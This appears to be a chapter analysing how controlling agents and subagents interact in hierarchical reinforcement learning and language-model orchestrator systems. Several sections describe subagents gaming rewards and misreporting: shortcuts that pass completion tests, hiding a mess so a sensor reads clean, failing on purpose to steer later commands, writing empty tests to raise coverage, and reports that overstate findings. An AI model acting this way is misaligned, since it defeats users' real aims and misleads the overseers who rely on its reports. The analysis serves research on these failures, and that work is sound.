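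The multi-agent model in Chapter 7 of Leike's thesis can be used to describe controlling agents and subagents that adapt to each other. Several agents act in a shared world, and each observes only its own actions, observations and rewards. An agent's *subjective environment* combines the shared world with the other agents' policies. It gives the probability of each thing the agent might observe next, given what the agent has done and observed so far. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem in its subjective environment.

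The thesis is about agents in general, but it can be applied to hierarchies. The controlling agent's subjective environment is the building plus the subagent. The controlling agent sends commands to this environment and gets back a changed building and a rating. The subagent's subjective environment is the building plus the controlling agent, which it observes only through commands and synthetic rewards.

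*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, shows that an agent's subjective environment doesn't depend on its own policy. Leike, a co-author, had earlier written that it does, because the other agents react to what the agent does. But the agent's policy cancels when the probabilities are written out. The environment already specifies how the others would react to each action, and that specification stays the same however often the agent takes the action. So a subagent can change which commands it gets by acting differently, and the link between its actions and later commands is another regularity it could learn.

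### Can an agent learn to predict agents like itself?

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the different worlds it might be in, and updates them as it observes more. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who know the rules of a game and play it repeatedly end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The result assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do.

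It is hard to give a Bayesian agent a prior that covers other agents like itself, because the agent usually has to be more powerful than anything its prior covers. Leike illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only opponents that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these opponents is another policy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be right. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a policy that neither player considered.

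The solution in the thesis gives all the agents a "reflective oracle". This imaginary device answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself queries the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. With the oracle, the agents can consider a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best replies to mixtures of policies in the set.

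Leike then proves that agents can approach equilibrium without knowing the game. The agents must be asymptotically optimal on average, and the game must be computable, with the oracle's help if needed. Then, for any ε above zero, the probability that a given agent is within ε of its best reply tends to 1. An agent can meet the optimality condition by Thompson sampling, in which it repeatedly picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts optimally for that world for a while.

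Ordinary Bayesian agents can get stuck in a losing strategy if they don't know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. Leike constructs a pair in which one agent plays heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads, losing two rounds out of three. The loser never tries tails because, under its prior, any change would very likely bring zero reward forever.

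Several assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to a real hierarchy:

- All the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, but speculate that it might suit "subagents within a cognitive architecture".
- The agents explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, which can lead them into traps. Both levels could then be giving their best replies from inside one.
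- The result holds only in the limit. A program can approximate the agents' policies as closely as anyone likes, but it can't tell how close it has come.
- Agents learn good replies only to situations that actually occur.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), the conference version of this work, calls the solution "purely theoretical". Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully prove the case Kalai and Lehrer had asked about, in which Bayesian players know the game, and they supply that proof. For hierarchies, the theorem mainly shows that two levels can learn to predict each other without an infinite regress, but it doesn't show that the result will be good.

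### A stable arrangement that is bad for the top-level goal

Leike points out that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up always defecting, since that is also an equilibrium. A hierarchy can settle into a bad arrangement even more easily. Suppose the controlling agent can give an ambitious command, such as cleaning the whole kitchen, or an easy one, such as wiping a table. The subagent can do the task properly or take a shortcut that still passes the completion test. Each cell of the payoff table lists the controlling agent's payoff first and the subagent's second.

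| Command | Subagent works properly | Subagent takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Easy | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |

The shortcut gives the subagent a reward of 3 instead of 2 whatever the command, so training favours it. Once the subagent takes shortcuts, the controlling agent gets 0 from an ambitious command and 2 from an easy one, so it gives easy commands, although a reward of 4 was possible. Neither level can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one. In MAXQ's terms, it is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

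When the game is repeated, the subagent still takes the shortcut every time in every equilibrium. It can always get 3 by taking the shortcut, and no outcome gives it more, so the controlling agent has nothing to threaten it with. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players can keep each other cooperating by threatening to defect later.

The arrangement also hides the problem from the test for divergence, which holds the controlling agent's policy fixed. Under ambitious commands, switching to the shortcut raises the subagent's score from 2 to 3 and lowers the top-level result from 4 to 0, so the pair is divergent. Under easy commands, the same switch leaves the top-level result at 2, so the test detects no divergence. An engineer testing the finished system would see a reliable subagent and a rather unambitious controlling agent, and would find the fault only by trying commands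 that the controlling agent has stopped giving.

Even fixing the reward may not be enough. Suppose the designer raises the subagent's payoff for proper work on ambitious commands from 2 to 3.5. Ambitious commands and proper work now form an equilibrium, but the old arrangement can persist because the controlling agent has stopped giving ambitious commands. The subagent therefore never practises them under the new reward, and the controlling agent never learns that they would now succeed. The designer may have to make the controlling agent give some ambitious commands for a while.

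### When the same command stops having the same effect

Real systems may not settle at all, which is a more immediate difficulty. Leike notes that reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume an environment whose rules stay the same, and that other learning agents break this assumption.

Suppose the controlling agent sends the robot to the kitchen on Monday, and the subagent, still clumsy, gets stuck in the corridor. The system stores the command "kitchen", the robot's final location in the corridor, and a reward of 0. By Friday the subagent reaches the kitchen every time, but Monday's entry still lowers the system's estimate of the command's value. The system could learn only from recent entries, but it would need far more practice.

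Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old entries and change the commands recorded in them. In their system, HIRO, a command is a desired change in the position of the robot's body and limbs, and the subagent loses more reward the further it is from the target. When HIRO reuses an old entry, it looks for the command that would make today's subagent most likely to repeat the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original command, the movement that actually happened, and eight random variations on that movement. If aᵢ is the action recorded at step i, and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the action today's subagent would choose in the same state under a candidate command, HIRO picks the candidate with the smallest

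Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖².

Monday's entry might then become "go to the corridor", with the same ending and reward. The revised entry fairly describes what that command does on Friday.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. Its best policies succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. An imitation of FeUdal Networks never succeeded at any of these tasks, though the researchers had to build it themselves because the original code was not available. HIRO also did quite well without relabelling, and relabelling made a clear difference only on the two block tasks.

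They also tried training the subagent for two million steps and then freezing it, so that the controlling agent's commands kept the same effects. This did better than HIRO on a simple task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the subagent needed to keep learning as the robot reached new places.

### Learning as if the subagent were already perfect

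*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents a different approach, called Hierarchical Actor-Critic. If the controlling agent orders the robot to go to A and it ends up at B, the system records the order as B, which is called a "hindsight action". Every recorded order then seems to have worked perfectly, so the controlling agent can learn which sequence of places leads to the goal without waiting for the subagent to improve.

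This creates a new problem, because the controlling agent never learns what happens when it sets a subgoal that the subagent can't reach. It may then overvalue subgoals that are much too far away. The system therefore sometimes tests a subgoal by having the subagent follow its current policy without random exploration. If the subagent doesn't reach the subgoal within its limit of H attempts, the controlling agent gets a penalty of −H.

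Three-level agents did better than two-level agents in all the tasks, and two-level agents did better than flat ones. The two-level version also beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight actions, because Levy and colleagues also trained both levels with a technique that HIRO lacks, which treats a place the robot happened to reach as if it had been the goal. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), both kinds of relabelling sped up learning in a U-shaped maze, and HIRO's kind worked better. Which kind is better probably depends on the task and the rest of the system.

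The important difference for divergence is that HIRO estimates what commands achieve with the current subagent, while Hierarchical Actor-Critic estimates what they would achieve with an ideal one. (Yan and Lipton's labellers had the same choice when they judged outlines.) In the game above, a controlling agent trained in HIRO's way could learn that the subagent takes shortcuts when given ambitious commands, and settle for easy ones. One trained with hindsight actions might keep giving ambitious commands and getting 0. The penalty for missed subgoals wouldn't correct this, because a shortcut that passes the completion test doesn't count as a miss.

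Hindsight actions also require a reward that ignores how the subagent reached a state, since nobody knows what path an ideal subagent would have taken. Levy and colleagues give the controlling agent a reward of 0 if the goal has been reached and −1 if it hasn't. If the subagent knocked over a plant on the way, neither level's reward would change.

### Subgoals that suit both levels

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, argue that most methods let one level dominate. If the controlling agent adapts too much to a weak subagent, the robot stays near its starting point. If the controlling agent ignores what the subagent can do, it sets impossible subgoals, and the subagent learns little from failing at them.

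The BrHPO method measures how reachable a subgoal was by dividing the robot's distance from it at the end of the subtask by the distance at the start. A robot that starts 10 metres away and finishes 3 metres away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 scored by a robot that goes from 5 metres to 2. Training penalises both levels for a high ratio, so the controlling agent learns to choose subgoals within reach and the subagent learns to get closer to them.

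BrHPO learned faster and reached higher final success rates than a flat method and four other hierarchical methods, including HIRO, across a set of maze and robot-arm tasks. Its success rate in one maze stayed around 90% whether subtasks lasted 5, 10, 20 or 50 steps. Removing the controlling agent's penalty hurt performance more than removing the subagent's, which suggests that choosing sensible subgoals mattered more than trying harder to reach them. The method needs a subagent reward that varies with distance, so it doesn't suit subagents that only find out whether they succeeded.

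This is good evidence that the two levels can adapt to each other's abilities, but measuring reachability doesn't detect shortcuts. If the robot hides the mess and the sensor reads "clean", the measured distance is zero and neither level is penalized. When Luo and colleagues made the controlling agent's penalty for unreachable subgoals too large, the agent explored less and focused too much on setting subgoals that the subagent could reach. The controlling agent in the game also ends up giving easy commands, but because its subagent cheats rather than because it is weak.

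### Whether a subagent could steer its own commands

So far, the subagent has affected the commands it receives only by accident, but it could also have a reason to affect them. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each spill it mops, and its return covers the whole shift. When there are no spills left, the controlling agent sends it to charge, which earns nothing. If knocking over a cup takes 2 steps and mopping up takes 20, the robot can earn an extra 10 points in 220 steps by making its own spills.

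The subagent could also exploit the way the controlling agent learns. Suppose 400 steps remain, hard commands take 40 steps, easy ones take 10, and the subagent gets a reward of 1 for completing either kind. If it obeys ten hard commands, it gets 10. If the controlling agent switches to easy commands after three failures, the subagent can fail three times on purpose, which uses 120 steps, and then complete 28 easy commands in the remaining 280. Failing on purpose earns more than obeying as long as the switch comes after seven failures or fewer.

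Both schemes depend on the subagent's return including rewards from later commands, and on some commands yielding more reward than others for the same effort. The subagent in the ambitious-or-easy game has no reason to steer, because it gets a reward of 3 from the shortcut either way. Deliberate failure also requires the controlling agent to learn from the failures soon enough for the subagent to benefit. If the controlling agent updates its policy only between shifts and the subagent's return ends with the shift, the subagent loses reward by failing on purpose. A subagent that learns by trial and error has to discover the trick by chance, whereas one that plans might work it out.

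This argument rests on how the rewards add up, and the experiments with HIRO, Hierarchical Actor-Critic and BrHPO did not look for such behaviour. HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic also give subagents little reason for it. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, Levy and colleagues set the discount factor to zero when a subagent reaches its subgoal, so nothing that happens afterwards counts. In HIRO, Nachum and colleagues train the subagent as if its present command would continue indefinitely, so training doesn't account for the next command. FeUdal Networks are more exposed, because the subagent accumulates synthetic reward while its directions keep changing.

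The obvious remedy is to count the subagent's reward only up to the end of each subgoal. The subagent then gains nothing by knocking over a cup after mopping a spill, and if it fails a hard command, it just loses the point for that command. But it also loses any incentive to leave things in a good state, even if a bad one makes its own next task harder. A final reward equal to the controlling agent's value for the end state would restore some of that incentive without rewarding the subagent for getting easier commands, provided that the value estimates are good.

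If a subagent's reward ends with its current command, it has no incentive to steer the controlling agent's later commands, but it can still influence them. The subagent in the game is rewarded only for its current command, yet the controlling agent still learns from the subagent's shortcuts to give less demanding commands.

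## Language-model systems that delegate to subagents

The controlling agents described so far choose from a set of commands and learn from experience what each one achieves. A language model that delegates instead writes a new command for each job in ordinary language. Its weights and those of its subagents usually stay fixed while the job runs.

### How an orchestrator hands out work

*SwarmBench* (2026) defines an orchestrator as a single model that plans a task, creates subagents while the work is under way, and combines their results. For each subagent it specifies:

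- a role, such as "security reviewer";
- the model that will fill the role;
- the tools that the subagent may use;
- a prompt describing the subtask, which is the subagent's brief.

Commercial versions can be simpler. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, available in beta with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, every subagent uses the same model and tools as the "root" agent that leads the work. One of OpenAI's examples is a request to review a proposed change to a program, which runs roughly as follows:

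1. The root agent starts three subagents and gives each a task: check correctness, check security, or look for missing tests.
2. Each subagent works in its own context, the text that a model has in front of it. The security reviewer therefore doesn't have to read through the test reviewer's notes.
3. The root agent waits for messages. Meanwhile it can send a subagent more information, give it a further task or interrupt it.
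4. When the findings are in, the root agent removes duplicates, settles conflicts and writes one review for the user.

Subagents can start subagents of their own. By default, at most three run at once, but OpenAI sets no fixed limit on their total number or how deeply they can be nested. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, or when several agents would compete to change the same thing.

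Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, built its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The researchers told one agent, the lead, to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the other 999 to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear.

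### A written brief in place of a reward

The 2016 argument assumed that subagents would learn from frequent rewards given by the level above. In a service like OpenAI's, the orchestrator gives no rewards. The subagent reads its brief, does the job with the skills its developer trained into it, and reports back. The orchestrator still makes relatively few, abstract decisions, as the argument assumed. Whether the premise about correct completion holds now depends on the quality of the brief and how well the orchestrator can check the report.

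The test for divergence also needs a small change because no synthetic reward shapes the subagent during the job. Researchers can instead score the subagent's work against the brief alone and against what the user asked for, then check whether a change in the work can raise one score while lowering the other.

Suppose the orchestrator tells the test reviewer to raise the share of code that the tests run from 70% to 90%. The subagent can do this by adding tests that run more lines but check nothing. This fully meets the instruction but leaves the user worse off, because the untested code no longer shows up in the figures.

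Here the orchestrator left something out of the brief. Of the reasons a subagent's work can diverge from the user's aim, an omission is probably the easiest to find, because people can compare the brief with the original request. The orchestrator can also send a correction if it notices the omission before the subagent finishes.

Limits on how a subagent does its job may also depend on the instructions it is given. OpenAI's subagents share all the tools in the request, so a subagent that should only read the code can also change it if the developer has supplied an editing tool.

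A subagent also has habits from earlier training that its instructions don't mention. If its developer rewarded it for passing tests, it may look for the quickest way to pass them, no matter who assigns the task. Three reviewers that run on the same model share these habits, so they may all miss the same bug.

A subagent's report to the orchestrator may overstate what the subagent achieved. Keeping their contexts separate makes this harder to detect, because the orchestrator typically receives a summary without the searches and failed attempts behind it. The orchestrator must then judge the work much as a critic would if it had to rely on the subagent's own account.

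### Training only the orchestrator

Some developers train delegation by reinforcement learning. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a method that trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator learns from their reports as it would from web pages or any other observation.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents because training them together with the controlling agent was unstable and made it hard to assign credit. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did well.

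The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The other two deal with ways in which training can go wrong:

- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. It is there to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself.
- r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. It is there to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way.

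r_parallel, which rewards starting subagents, creates the problem that r_finish addresses. If starting a subagent earned 0.1 and a perfect result earned 1, for example, ten idle subagents would earn as much as a perfect result. r_finish, the completion term, makes idle subagents less rewarding, but an orchestrator could also raise its completion rate by handing out trivial subtasks. The Kimi Team reduces the weights of both terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that eventually only r_perf, the reward for the final result, remains. Habits the orchestrator learned earlier are then reinforced only if they improve that result.

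In this design, the controlling agent receives the rewards that could conflict with the top-level goal. The subagents don't learn, so they can't discover new ways to exploit it.

The Kimi Team also limits the time a run may take, counted in "critical steps". For each stage of the work, the count is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

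Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage takes 41 critical steps, although the agents took 61 steps altogether. Dividing the same work evenly, at 20 steps each, would reduce the critical-step count to 21. Adding a fourth subagent that does nothing useful for five steps changes neither critical-step count, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises padding.

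The Kimi Team tested the system with and without subagents on three benchmarks, and it did better with them on all three. BrowseComp questions require persistent web searching, and WideSearch tasks require gathering many facts from many sources.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
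| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp doesn't require delegation. A single agent comes within 3.5 points of the full system if it uses context management, which compresses or discards old material as the context fills up. The next largest gain was on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks the team designed to reward dividing the work. The case for delegation is stronger on speed, because the single agent took between 3 and 4.5 times as long to reach the same score on WideSearch.

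In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of freezing the subagents. If the developer later runs the newly trained model as both orchestrator and subagent, the orchestrator has to direct subagents that behave differently from the ones it trained with.

### Training both levels on the final answer

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Ant Group, train the two levels together with a method called LEAD-RL. One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. It attempts every question four times, and an attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for attempt j compares its reward with the average of the four:

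A_j = (R_j − mean R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the four answers are right, those attempts get about +1 and the others about −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every attempt gets 0 and nobody learns anything from that question.

The orchestrator learns from this signal directly. Giving all the subagents the same signal would be the simplest way to train them, but it would reward a subagent for a misleading report that the orchestrator corrected and penalize it for a useful report that the orchestrator ignored.

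LEAD-RL therefore uses another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge each report. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the evidence that the subagent's tools returned. It isn't told how the attempt turned out. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label determines how much of the team's signal the subagent receives:

| Label | Better than average attempt (+1) | Worse than average attempt (−1) |
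|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The system then divides each signal by the number of subagents in the attempt with nonzero signals, so starting more subagents doesn't multiply their influence on training. Another weight, which changes during training, controls how much the subagents' role counts overall.

A subagent has only a limited reason to fool this judge, because a "helpful" label can spare it the blame for a failure but earns it nothing unless the team also does well. The scheme is weaker at encouraging candour. In a failed attempt, a subagent that admits it found nothing gets the same −1 as one that confidently names the wrong person. The cautious report scores better only in successful attempts, where it gets +1 and the misleading one gets 0.

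Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp. All three reinforcement learning methods started from the supervised version and used the same training data. The last column gives the average number of critical steps per question.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
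| Reinforcement learning for the orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both levels, same signal for everyone | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both levels, signal filtered by the judge | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

In the version that gave every agent the same signal, subagents trained on exactly the top-level reward, yet the share of helpful reports fell six points from where it started and the share of harmful ones rose slightly. Aligning a subagent's reward with the top-level goal evidently doesn't guarantee that the subagent learns to serve that goal, because it also has to receive credit for the right things.

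The differences in accuracy are less convincing. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two independent runs at this accuracy is about 1.8 points. LEAD-RL beat shared credit by 2.5 points and the supervised version by only 1. Most of the improvement came from supervised training, which raised the model's score with subagents from 58.0% to 72.5% before any reinforcement learning. LEAD-RL also took 39% fewer critical steps than the supervised version, a much larger effect, even though the reward had no term for reducing them. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports save the orchestrator from searching again, though they did not measure this directly.

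The figures for helpful and harmful reports also warrant some caution, because the same rubric filtered the training signal and scored the reports. The subagents may partly have learned to write reports that score well on that rubric.

Training seemed to teach Ling-3-Flash to benefit from delegation. Before training, it answered 59.0% of the questions on its own and 58.0% with subagents. After the full training, it answered 66.5% on its own and 73.5% with subagents. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, gained 7.9 points from subagents in the same system without this training, so a capable enough model may not need it.

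The poor result for training the orchestrator alone doesn't refute the Kimi Team's approach. Wu and colleagues used a smaller model and rewarded only the final answer, whereas the Kimi Team also temporarily rewarded its orchestrator for starting subagents and for completed subtasks.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) describes another joint design, with separate models for the two roles. The main agent can use a mathematical reasoning tool, while the subagents search the web and open pages. After each batch of attempts, the server that trains the main agent writes the main agent's rewards to a shared database. The server that trains the subagents uses those rewards to calculate the subagents' own. An advantage of separate models is that updating one role doesn't alter the other, as it can when a single model plays both.

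Both joint designs reward subagents partly for the final result, but Gandhi and colleagues did better by rewarding each subagent for its own subtask. That approach requires a reliable check of every subtask, while the filter in LEAD-RL requires questions with known answers. Neither is available for much of the work people delegate, such as deciding whether a program is well designed.

### Reports that mislead the orchestrator

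LEAD-RL provides one of the few published measurements of how often subagents misinform an orchestrator. Across the four versions, between 9.9% and 13.8% of subagent reports were harmful. At those rates, an orchestrator that collects ten reports would receive about one harmful report on average.

Wu and colleagues' system already had a copy of the model check each report before it reached the orchestrator, to verify that the report covered the brief and that the evidence supported it. If a report failed, the subagent had to revise it or do more research. The harmful reports presumably passed this check, which is not very surprising when the verifier and the subagent are the same model.

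A report counts as harmful only if it makes a confident claim that would push the investigation towards a wrong answer, for instance by endorsing the wrong candidate, presenting a guess as established fact or inventing evidence. Unsuccessful searches count as neutral, as does any report that the judge labels with confidence below 0.8. However, the judge receives at most 8,000 characters of a subagent's evidence, so it may miss the passage that supports a claim.

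The label covers both subagents that inflate their findings and subagents that make mistakes, so these figures can't establish that subagents pursue the appearance of success over the real goal. The verifier's pass rates for different kinds of report would be better evidence. If it passed confident wrong reports more often than honest reports of an unresolved search, subagents could gain by overstating their results. That would meet the definition of divergence, with the verifier's approval as the subagent's own score.

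The clearest cases of gaming in trained systems of this kind involve the delegating agent, as in Moonshot's spurious parallelism and the needless subagents in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game. This may reflect where researchers have looked. Designers have rewarded orchestrators for delegating and then checked whether they delegated sensibly, but much less work has tested whether subagents satisfy a brief in ways that work against the user's interests.

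Mathematical subtasks avoid part of the problem. In Anthropic's experiments with Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a subagent can't present a faulty proof as a finished one. For this narrow kind of subtask, the 2016 premise about correct completion holds about as well as it can.

But Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an account of an earlier run in August 2026, describes how one agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but a second agent saw that the proof depended on a result that the project had rated at months of work. There was a shortcut for the specific curve that the theorem needs, but not for the more general curve in the lemma. A subagent that took on the general version would have been following its instructions but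 doing unnecessarily difficult work. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, which caught several false ones early.

### When agents share a goal but lose track of each other

Many delegation failures are unrelated to the subagents' goals. According to Martin and colleagues, Claude's early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The solution was a platform with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could query the graph to find which pieces were ready to work on.

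The later experiment with 1,000 agents replaced this platform with an ordinary shared database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The team used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as the August run, and its proof was a seventh as long. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new arrangement, because the agents started with 47 lemmas already proved and a list of 59 milestones toward the theorem, and they ran on a newer model.

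When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half the runs had too little memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed the bottleneck.

One way to separate these cases from divergence is to ask whether the failure would persist if every agent knew what the others were doing. Two agents that unknowingly prove the same lemma would stop duplicating the work, but a subagent rewarded for test coverage would keep writing empty tests.

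The distinction is harder to apply when agents work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everyone. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people, though these failures varied a good deal between models.

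These agents were peers serving different users, so some conflict was built into the set-up, but better coordination still helped. When the agents shared a budget, naming a leader and stating clear priorities improved results. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning those orders did.

Results about peer agents may make delegation to subagents look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a well-defined request and response. They have more trouble as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. An orchestrator with subagents is much closer to the first arrangement. Relying on a well-defined request makes delegation efficient, but it also limits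 what the subagent learns about the user's aims to what the request contains.

### Whose instructions a subagent follows

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these partly specify who has authority when models direct each other.

OpenAI's Model Spec centers on a "chain of command". OpenAI explains that instructions can come from the company itself, from developers who build on its models, and from users, and that their levels of authority determine which instruction applies when they conflict. The framework also covers incomplete instructions, which is directly relevant to subagents given little detail about their task. OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

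The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gave tool outputs no authority by default, so an orchestrator that received a subagent's report as tool output would treat any instruction in it as information. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. On that reading, a subagent told to raise test coverage should write tests that would catch errors, since that is plainly why the user wants the coverage.

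Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a Claude instance that directs other instances (an orchestrator) acts as their operator (a business or developer that builds on the model) or user. A subagent should therefore treat the orchestrator's instructions much as it would treat a request from a person in that role, and within the same limits. The orchestrator should treat what the subagent sends back as information to evaluate, not as an instruction.

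So under both companies' rules, authority flows mainly downwards. This prevents a subagent, or a web page it quotes, from taking over the job by putting commands in a report. It protects much less against false statements of fact. If a subagent confidently names the wrong person in its report, the orchestrator can follow every rule about authority and still believe it, because the report contains no commands.

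The rules also describe the behavior the companies are aiming for, which can differ from what a trained model does. The instruction to serve the user's intent may be especially hard to follow for a subagent that never sees the user's request. If the orchestrator asks only for 90% test coverage, the subagent has to guess what the tests are for, and the quickest way to reach 90% is still to write tests that check nothing.
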